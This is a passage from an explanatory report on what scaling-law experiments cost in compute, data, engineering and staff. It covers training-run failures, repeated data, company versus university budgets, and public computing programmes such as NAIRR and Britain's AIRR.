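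Someone could therefore make the gains from scale look steep by allowing many attempts per problem, or show a plateau by allowing only one. Neither choice would be wrong, but a comparison between two models means little unless both had the same number of attempts. Multiple attempts are also less useful in practice than the pass rate suggests, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. A programmer who can run the code can find the attempt that works, but a user who can't tell which answer is right benefits much less.

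### What evaluations cost

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. A test that requires T tokens therefore uses T/(3D) as much compute as training the model on D tokens, whatever the model's size. The next table applies this to a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which costs about $211 to train. The answer lengths are illustrative.

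| Test | Tokens | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with four options, 100 tokens per option | 400,000 | under 0.001% |
| 128 problems, 10,000 attempts of 200 tokens | 256 million | 0.4% |
| 8,500 problems, 10,000 attempts of 200 tokens | 17 billion | 28% |
| 128 problems, 10,000 attempts of 12,000 tokens | 15 billion | 26% |
| 8,500 problems, 10,000 attempts of 12,000 tokens | 1 trillion | 1,700% |

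Multiple-choice tests take almost no compute, which helps explain why so much of the evidence on abilities comes from them. Testing a small model with repeated attempts and long reasoning can take more compute than training it did. Testing's true share of compute is probably higher than estimated, because generating one token at a time uses the chip less efficiently than training does. A scaling study also has to repeat the test for every model and checkpoint in the fit.

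Schaeffer and colleagues reduced evaluation costs by using only 128 randomly chosen problems from each test, whereas GSM8K, for example, has 8,500 in all. The smaller samples make scores less precise, with a standard error of about four points for a score near 50 percent, although using the same problems for every model makes comparisons between models somewhat more reliable.

In reinforcement learning, regular evaluation adds to the compute a scaling experiment needs. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, the model generated 76,800 answers for training in every 100 steps and another 16,000 to measure progress, so measuring progress for the scaling curve added about a fifth to the number of answers generated.

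## Data, engineering and staff that scaling experiments need

A scaling experiment needs text, reliable hardware and skilled people as well as computing time. All three are easy to find for the small sweeps described so far, but a validation run at 1e23 FLOP needs hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of chips working in sync, and someone who can diagnose why the run has stopped.

### Token needs and open corpora

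If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. The largest model in Delphi, a scaling suite from the open laboratory Marin, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 628 billion tokens using 1e23 FLOP. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, trained with a tenth of that compute, used 160 billion tokens. Tokens therefore grew about fourfold, slightly more than the 3.2 times that equal growth implies. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run at 1e26 FLOP would need about 18 trillion tokens.

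All the runs in a series can reuse the same text because each model starts from scratch. The corpus only has to be large enough for the run with the most tokens, which in an IsoFLOP sweep is a small model at the largest budget. One of Delphi's runs at 3e20 FLOP, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, needed only 7 billion tokens because its model had 6.7 billion parameters. A model with 400 million parameters would need 125 billion tokens at the same budget.

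The runs should also use the same mixture of sources. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that a scaling law typically requires models that differ only in size and amount of training. If the mixture changes too, its effect on the loss can look like an effect of scale. Marin changed the mixture several times while training a model with 8 billion parameters. Loss on C4 web text rose sharply after one change and fell after another. The team suspects that differences in formatting caused this but did not investigate.

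Keeping each source's share of the mixture fixed is not enough when one source is small. WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, has about 117 million tokens. If it makes up a tenth of the mixture, a run of 1 billion tokens doesn't get through it once, while a run of 16 billion goes through it about 14 times. The short run therefore overstates how much WikiText the long one should use. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) correct for this by shrinking every source along with the run, so that the number of repeats stays the same. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, tests at a sixteenth of the full length then found the best share of web text to within 0.10, compared with 0.85 without the correction. For a model with 30 million parameters, the correction roughly doubled the error.

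Several open corpora are now large enough for serious scaling work. Marin has used DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and Nemotron-CC, a larger one from the chipmaker Nvidia that includes synthetic text. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3 for the models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). At 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of D tokens is enough for a training run of about 0.3 × D² FLOP. The last column of the table gives this figure for each corpus.

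| Corpus | Tokens | Largest compute-optimal run without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 sample for small budgets | 150 billion | 7e21 FLOP |
| DCLM | about 3.7 trillion when Marin began to run low | 4e24 FLOP |
| Nemotron-CC | about 5 trillion in Marin's single pass | 8e24 FLOP |
| Dolma 3 training mix | about 6 trillion | 1e25 FLOP |
| Dolma 3 full pool | 9 trillion | 2.4e25 FLOP |

An open corpus saves a group from collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens, but two groups that use the same one may still train on slightly different text. *SwaFlow* (2026), which trains a new suite on the Dolma 3 mix, gets a different token count, 6.35 trillion, because it splits text differently. The Dolma 3 release marks duplicate passages but includes no instructions for removing them, so *SwaFlow* keeps them. These duplicates make up 1.6 percent of the web text. Keeping them doesn't affect comparisons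 within the suite but could slightly affect comparisons with Olmo.

### When unique text runs out

Pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows about 3 percent, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore increasingly train on the same text more than once.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much the repeats help, mainly with models of 23 to 361 million parameters. If a model trains on D tokens in total, of which U are unique, the value of a repeated token is:

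η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. For example, if four passes over 1 billion tokens do as well as 3.4 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.8 of a fresh one on average. In the experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

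By this measure, an outside group would have enough text to test a scaling law at 1e26 FLOP, using two passes over the full Dolma 3 pool. A run at 1e27 FLOP would need more than six passes, and the repeated text would be much less useful. These estimates are rough because a compute-optimal model at 1e26 FLOP would be about 2,500 times larger than the largest model in Chai and Xiong's main grid.

When unique text is limited, extra compute eventually makes the model worse. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes, at about 2.6e18 FLOP. A larger model or more passes would raise the loss, because the model increasingly memorises its training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that the penalty for repeating data grows faster than the number of repeats,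 and more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora. A group that runs short of text could therefore see its loss curve flatten or turn upward and wrongly conclude that scaling had stopped working.

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, show that the limit depends on how researchers train the model. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and set no cap on compute. With the usual settings, both more passes over the text and larger models eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then retuned the weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. After this change, loss fell steadily with model size, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters.

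They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 |
| Retuned weight decay, as model size goes to infinity | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, as their number goes to infinity | 3.27 |
| Ensemble, as both model size and number go to infinity | 3.17 |

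Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the loss in the last row. That figure depends on two extrapolations, the second based on the first. They also trained an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which the usual method would need 3.75 times as much text to match. This is still a large gain. They found similar gains when they repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but nobody has shown that the gains persist with trillions of tokens.

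The public logs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* cover about 2,000 runs, and the team did many smaller runs beforehand to build intuition. Most of the work went into finding good settings and training ensembles. So working with little data saved the team from collecting text but increased the number of runs.

### From one machine to hundreds of chips

A small model fits on one chip, and if the server crashes, the researcher can simply restart the job. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 384 gigabytes, twice the memory of an Nvidia B200, if the parameters and the optimiser's running averages are 32-bit numbers, as in Marin's runs. For larger models, the training software splits the model, the text or both across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step, so one slow chip delays all the others.

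Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the engineering work behind large training jobs on a Korean cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. When one job grew from 16 servers to 60, processing speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, and engineers had to change how the model was divided among the GPUs to recover the lost speed. A data-loading fault made the job take over eight hours to start. Diagnosing a storage bottleneck took staff from several organisations. The bottleneck appeared at 60 servers but not in tests on two to four, so a group can't rely on small tests to find every such problem.

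Hardware failures also become routine as the number of chips grows. The table combines Lablup's records, its figures for Meta's Llama 3, and an estimate from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Meta.

| Cluster | GPUs | Average time between failures or interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup's | 504 | 3.2 days |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
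| Meta's larger cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes |

Engineers usually protect a training run against failures by saving regular checkpoints, which include the optimiser's state. After a failure, all the chips go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. More frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work but put more load on storage. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 44 percent of the time for training. They raised the figure to 80 percent by restarting only the group of chips that contained the fault while the others kept training.

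Interruptions waste a noticeable amount of GPU time even in runs on about a thousand GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, training should take about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the run took about 977,000. Roughly a fifth of the GPU time, worth nearly $500,000 at $2.50 an hour, was lost to crashes and other slowdowns. A group that budgets for a steady 40 percent utilisation in a run of this size should add a margin for such losses.

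Faults that don't stop the run can be worse for a scaling experiment, because they may change the loss without anyone noticing. In one case at Meta, a faulty server corrupted 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such numerical errors to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

### Marin's 8B and 32B runs

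Marin's published histories of two large training runs are unusually open about mistakes. Both runs used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 12.7 trillion tokens in five unplanned phases. It started on two linked blocks of chips and moved to a larger block after 2.7 trillion tokens, where the team tripled the batch size to make better use of the hardware. When the DCLM dataset ran low, the team lowered the learning rate to finish training, but then it got more computing time, so it raised the rate again and switched to the Nemotron-CC dataset.

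Meanwhile, in side experiments, the team took a copy of the model saved before the learning rate went back up and lowered the rate much further. The copy's training loss began to rise slowly. Resetting the optimiser and removing weight decay made no difference. The team then used detailed logging and found that the weights in the last layer were growing out of control. A small penalty on the size of the layer's outputs, known as z-loss, fixed the problem. The team added it to the last phase of the main run and now uses it by default.

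The 32-billion-parameter run reused most of the recipe from the 8-billion-parameter run. According to Marin, it began on four blocks of preemptible chips, which Google could take back at any time. When capacity became scarce, the team dropped to three blocks and had to change the batch size to make it divisible by three. The team later moved the run to a reserved cluster.

The larger model also had many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). At first it recovered quickly, but after 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable. By then the run had used about 5e23 FLOP, worth roughly $900,000 on rented H100s, so the team tried hard to save it.

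| Attempted fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter limit on gradients, the signals that set each update | Spikes continued |
| Limit on unusually large updates | Spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
| Skipping steps with unusually large updates | Spikes continued |
| Rebuilding the optimiser's state | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes again |
| Switching to another optimiser, Muon | Spikes came slightly later, then the loss climbed |
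| Adding QK-norm | Spikes disappeared |

QK-norm keeps the numbers that determine how much weight a model gives each earlier token within a stable range. The team added it to the existing model instead of starting again. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stayed stable for the remaining trillions of tokens. Marin had left QK-norm out because the 8B run and a 70B trial had both been stable without it. So a recipe that works at one size can fail at a larger one, and a short trial may not reveal the problem.

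Two data faults appeared near the end of training. An old cached file had introduced test questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into the training text. This lowered the model's score under the standard test format, because the leaked questions used a different format. The shuffling method was also too regular, so the training loss shifted when the model reached a different kind of document. Marin corrected both faults and repeated the last 1.07 trillion tokens of training. The discarded attempt had used about 2e23 FLOP, twice as much as Delphi's largest run.

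Both runs produced good models but would make poor data points for a scaling law, because the text, batch size and other settings changed during training. A scaling suite needs a fixed recipe, so the team has to find any faults in it before the runs start.

### Staff and shared software

Large model releases often have hundreds of authors. *Olmo 3* lists 67, including 30 core contributors, though many of the 67 worked on data, testing or later training stages instead of the main run. A typical doctoral project is far smaller. *Pre-training under infinite compute* has four authors, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* has two. These smaller projects mainly require skill in experimental design, tuning and statistics. A large run also needs people who understand networks, storage, data processing and hardware faults, and who can respond when the run breaks.

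Marin's 32B run shows how small the team can be. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), one full-time research engineer kept the run going through the summer of 2025, mostly while working on other projects, with advice from a few doctoral students. The post credits reliable TPUs and mature software. Google has an interest in that explanation, but Marin's detailed public records support the account of the run itself. The headcount excludes the people who built the software and datasets and those who maintained the chips.

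Much of that work only has to be done once. Anyone can use Marin's experiment system and improved shuffling method, or the training and deduplication code released with Olmo 3. Kim and colleagues ran their 2,000 experiments on Marin's system, so their team of four didn't have to build one. Other teams can also reuse lessons such as the value of QK-norm, though a new architecture may bring new problems.

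Other costs recur with every large run and grow with its size. They include computing time, checkpoint storage, repeated work after failures, and the hours engineers spend watching the run and diagnosing faults. Open software reduces these costs but can't remove them. Sharing also spreads mistakes. For example, the GSM8K leak reached Marin in a bundle of data from another open project.

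## The gap between company and university budgets

Universities can download open corpora and training software for free, but they have to find their own computing time. Companies can pay for far more of it. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. A typical academic researcher had access to about four GPUs.

### What companies spend on experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, compares what three AI developers spent on the final training runs of their released models with what they spent on all other research computing. Two of the developers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing bills when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For the third, OpenAI, the analysis uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

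1. Take the company's research computing bill for the latest twelve months available.
2. List the models it released over a year that starts one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's computing some months before release.
3. Estimate the FLOP for each model's final run and convert it to dollars with the same formula as in the worked example above. For pre-training, they assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.
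4. Repeat the calculation 50,000 times, drawing new values from these ranges each time, to get a margin of error.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published totals and shares.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
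| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

For every dollar that went to a final training run, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research computing, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. This other spending includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu have no finer breakdown, so the share that went to scaling experiments is unknown.

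Ratios like these are unsurprising because sweeps use so much compute. An IsoFLOP sweep uses about ten times as much compute as one run at its largest budget, so a single sweep whose largest budget is a tenth of the final run's compute uses about as much as the final run. A company that compares several designs this way, and tunes each one, will use several times that amount.

The estimates are rough, but the final runs would have to cost about five times the estimate to reach half of OpenAI's total, and about four times the estimate to reach half of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share is less certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 percent.

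The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs because of failed jobs and idle time between runs. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs would still account for a minority of the FLOP at all three companies, about 18 percent at OpenAI, 22 percent at Z.ai and 37 percent at MiniMax.

A university that compares its budget with the price of a final run therefore underestimates the gap. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company that spends $176 million on a run at 1e26 FLOP would spend about $1.8 billion in total on research computing. A group that only wants to test a published law could skip most of the exploratory work included in that total. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders might also save money by copying what already works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea,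 but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

Spending has risen steeply since 2024. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, about half of the company's computing went to running models for customers and half to research. With the same split in 2026, research would get about $25 billion, and a run at 1e26 FLOP would cost less than 1 percent of that.

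OpenAI's final bill for 2026 may be higher, since its spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company projected about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

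### What a university lab can run

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for an experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for days. Better-equipped researchers could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 17 percent reported pre-training experiments with models below a billion parameters. Most used their GPUs to adapt or run existing models or to train small ones.

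The sample is small, and the team at Brown University recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. Access to GPUs also varied widely within it. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s through a national initiative.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to repeat the training of well-known models on such hardware. For each model and set of GPUs, they timed a few training steps and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original run. They tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as splitting the model across GPUs or recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. The table gives the fastest times for Pythia, the public model family used in the tests of generative abilities described earlier.

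| Model | Two RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 18 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Pythia 410M | 69 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| Pythia 1B | 109 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,040 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| Pythia 6.9B | 7,157 days | 170 days | 32 days |

The original developers trained Pythia 1B on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. With efficiency methods, four A100s can train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Without those methods, they would need 41 days. Choosing the right software settings can therefore matter as much to a small lab as buying more hardware.

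The 18-day figure is probably too optimistic. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, so the 6ND rule gives 1.8e21 FLOP for the one-billion-parameter model. To finish that in 18 days, four A100s would have to run at about 93 percent of their peak speed, which is hardly plausible for a real training run. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would take six weeks.

The next table assumes 40 percent utilisation and shows where a typical lab falls in the range of costs from the worked example. The eight-H100 server represents an unusually well-equipped group, since only 10 percent of the researchers surveyed had access to any H100s.

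| Experiment | Total FLOP | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at 3e20 FLOP | 3e20 | 1 week | 1 day |
| One run at 1e21 FLOP | 1e21 | 3 weeks | 4 days |
| Six-budget sweep, no tuning | 3.1e21 | 10 weeks | 11 days |
| Validation run at a factor of 100 | 3e22 | 2 years | 4 months |
| Six-budget sweep, 16 combinations of settings | 5e22 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Validation run at 1e23 FLOP | 1e23 | 6 years | 1 year |
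| Validation run at 1e26 FLOP | 1e26 | 6,400 years | 1,000 years |

A typical lab can therefore fit a scaling law to runs of up to about 3e20 FLOP, but can't tune every point or test the law at 100 times that compute within the length of a doctoral project. These times assume that nobody else needs the machine. Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Another 41 percent couldn't run a job across several servers.

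Renting would shorten the wait, but 85 percent of the respondents had no budget for it. Universities usually buy hardware because it costs less over time. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that an eight-A100 server costs under $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. Buying makes sense for a steady flow of small experiments but is poorly suited to a validation run, which needs many chips for a short time. A run at 1e23 FLOP takes three days on 1,000 rented H100s but a year on a server with eight.

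A newer survey suggests that academic projects have stayed small. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 229 first authors about 312 papers on large pre-trained models. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, most commonly one to four. The survey includes some company researchers and covers all kinds of work with these models, so it doesn't show how many GPUs a lab could obtain for a scaling experiment.

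### How the gap has changed research

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined the effects of unequal computing power using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It took 2012 as its starting point because a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that year, which made such hardware suddenly important for AI research. The study estimated how many papers different groups of companies and universities would have published at AI conferences without this change, using conferences in other areas of computer science as a comparison.

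| Group | Difference in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies on the Fortune 500 Global list | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | 5 fewer |

Elite universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly because companies chose them as research partners, so the divide also runs between universities. Ahmed and Wahed attribute it partly to computing power, because their analysis of the papers' text shows that large companies publish more on deep learning than universities do. This evidence is weaker than the paper counts, because companies also had private datasets and were hiring professors away from universities, and we can't tell from the text which advantage mattered most.

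*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines who trains large models. It covers 650 notable models and counts as large those in the top quarter for training compute among models of the same period. Academic labs' share of these large models fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams produced 81 percent in 2022. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one.

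Companies have since gained far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Its estimates for five leading developers, including OpenAI, total about 6.1 million. Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs in a typical research project stayed about the same from 2022 to 2024. Industry's share of the largest models has therefore probably not fallen below 81 percent, though this is inferred from computing power rather than a new count of models.

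Whether more computing power leads to more successful research is a separate question. Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and identified 5,889 that were about foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that people adapt to many uses. They compared the computing power used for these papers with several other measures.

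| Compared with | Relationship to computing power |
|---|---|
| Citations | Modest for the number of GPUs, stronger for their combined speed |
| National research funding | Positive |
| Acceptance at one conference, ICLR | Rejected papers used less on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily |
| Academic or industrial authors | No strong relationship |
| Subject and research method | No strong relationship |
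| Stage of model development | Pre-training studies used significantly more GPUs |

Well-known institutions tend to have both more hardware and more readers, so the link between GPUs and citations doesn't show that extra GPUs make a paper more influential. The data are also incomplete, as only 16.5 percent of the papers gave the number of GPUs used. The team could compare the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and in 46 percent of these the author reported using more GPUs. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the paper.

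The lack of a strong difference between academia and industry seems to conflict with Besiroglu and colleagues' finding that teams with industry authors at a 2021 conference reported hardware about five times as powerful on average. A few projects use enormous numbers of GPUs, which can make an average misleading. In Hao and colleagues' data, the mean for accepted papers is 46 GPUs and the median is four. A company researcher working on an ordinary paper may use no more hardware than a doctoral student.

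Published papers also leave out the experiments that researchers never attempted. A group with four GPUs chooses questions it can answer with four GPUs, so it will look adequately equipped in its papers. Only 13 percent of the foundation-model papers focused on pre-training, the stage most relevant to scaling laws because testing those laws usually means training models from scratch.

### Whether universities need to train large models

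Many important questions don't require a large model. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied than industry research and often needs little computing power. They also note that small improvements in a heavily studied area may interest a company more than a scientist. Hao and colleagues found highly cited papers from institutions with modest resources.

The history of scaling laws supports this view. Porian and colleagues, and Pearce and Song, used small models and algebra to explain the error in Kaplan and colleagues' law.

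But these inexpensive corrections depended on DeepMind having already spent heavily to train Chinchilla. A university has no such reference point for a run at 1e26 FLOP unless someone with enough money trains the model and publishes the results.

Small models can't settle some questions about scaling. A lab whose largest run is 1e21 FLOP must extrapolate by a factor of 100,000 to predict a frontier run at 1e26. Its advice about model size might still be useful at that scale, because a moderately wrong size wastes little compute. But the lab can't test whether the loss still follows the same curve, whether the training recipe stays stable, or what the resulting model can do.

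The argument that universities don't need scale therefore holds for most research on scaling laws, but not for the strongest claims. It can also distract from experiments of intermediate size, where extra money may help universities most. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images with text, largely to its training objective. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on one approach too early because too few groups could run such comparisons.

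A run at 1e22 FLOP costs about $17,600 and one at 1e23 about $176,000. Those are large sums for a lab with no budget for renting compute, but a research grant could cover the smaller run and perhaps the larger one. Universities could then test their own scaling laws at roughly 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit them, and repeat the test with different data or model designs.

Many university groups could study models near 1e26 FLOP without each having a huge cluster if they shared one carefully documented run, with its checkpoints and a matching series of smaller models. Even one such run would cost $176 million before any preparatory experiments, so a public programme or a company would need to pay for it.

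## What public computing programmes provide

Several governments give researchers free computing time on publicly funded machines. A small award covers a basic scaling sweep and a modest test of its forecast. Some larger awards could cover a validation run at 1e23 FLOP, which takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, but programmes direct many of these awards to fields such as medicine and energy. A run at 1e26 FLOP would occupy all of Britain's largest public machine for about 18 months.

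### The National AI Research Resource

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which federal agencies and companies share computing, data and AI models with researchers and teachers. The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that the pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) puts the number at about 900 after two and a half years. NSF says it has supported over 800 research projects through the pilot, with more than 25 private partners.

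Applicants can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time, according to a NAIRR Pilot presentation from January 2026. At least two reviewers read each proposal in roughly monthly rounds, and a committee with a member from every provider matches successful proposals to machines. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests. Research awards typically last 12 months and start-up awards up to three months, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff and students at one Californian university.

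In principle, a group could ask NAIRR for a large validation run, but the early pilot had little computing time to give. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the machines involved could perform 3.77e18 FLOP per second at full speed, about as much as 5,000 H100s. The AI projects received roughly 3.2e24 FLOP in total, equal to ten days of computing at that speed and about 3 percent of a 1e26 FLOP run. No single project could have used the whole capacity, because it was spread across separate systems with a total of about 29,000 GPUs and 27,500 CPUs.

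Company donations have added to the supply. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud provider, had promised the pilot one million H100 hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 1.4e24 FLOP, enough for 14 runs of 1e23 FLOP each.

In September 2026, NSF gave the programme a permanent organisation. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years. Its staff will build a national web portal, coordinate the providers and train users. The award won't add computing power for researchers, because NSF allows the centre to buy supporting equipment but not to buy or operate the hardware that runs users' projects. Even if the centre could spend the full $35 million renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would get 14 million GPU-hours, a fifth of what a run at 1e26 FLOP needs.

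A larger programme, NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), has the same restriction. It offers about $100 million for coordination, technical staff and training, in around ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years. Each hub is a consortium of universities and their partners, and it has to raise all the money for its computing from states, companies, philanthropists and its own members. NSF hopes its grants will prompt others to pay for machines. That may work in states with wealthy donors or willing legislatures, but a consortium that can't find the money for computing can't apply. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so it is too early to know how much computing the hubs will add.

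NSF does buy hardware through other programmes, and it has joined Nvidia in funding open models at the Allen Institute for AI. It put $20 million into Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech opened to researchers across the country in October (Georgia Tech, 2026). At least 90 percent of Nexus's capacity will go to the national science and engineering community through peer review, and the machine will also contribute to NAIRR. Georgia Tech expects users from fields such as drug discovery, neuroscience and aerospace, and its leading example is a Duke University team that simulates blood flow down to single cells. Scaling researchers will compete with projects like these for time on the machine.

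The Department of Energy can make much larger awards. Under DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*, one project can request up to 2 million of the 20 million node-hours available on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Each Frontier node is a server with four AMD accelerators, whose combined 16-bit peak is about 1.5 times that of an H100. At 40 percent utilisation, which may be hard to reach on this older machine, the maximum request would provide about 4.4e24 FLOP, more than seven times Chinchilla's training compute. All 20 million node-hours would provide less than half of 1e26 FLOP.

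### Britain's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, so the H100 figures used so far apply directly. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs.

In October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, replaced Dawn with a new Cambridge machine called Zenith in the scheme for first-time users. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart* lists 72 nodes, and university documentation lists eight AMD MI355X GPUs in each. The total of 576 GPUs is about a tenth of the number in Isambard-AI, though Zenith's are newer and faster. The government put £36 million into the Cambridge upgrade, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered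 Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). AIRR shares the machine with another national programme and the university itself. Zenith is designed for scientific simulation as well as AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer*.

Researchers apply for AIRR time through several routes, of which Gateway is the most open. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a Gateway project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours and must use them within three months. Small and medium-sized companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through Rapid Access. A third route, Innovator, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months but closed to applications in January 2026, according to government guidance in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The largest awards came from a separate call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity*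 (2025), which offered 200,000 or 1 million GPU-hours for AI in science and closed in December 2025.

The government has promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and has committed an extra £1 billion. With 20 times as many GH200s as Isambard-AI has now, the service could complete a run at 1e26 FLOP in about four weeks if it did nothing else. The expanded service may be smaller than that, because the government made the promise in January 2025, six months before it formally launched Isambard-AI, so the starting point may not include the whole machine.

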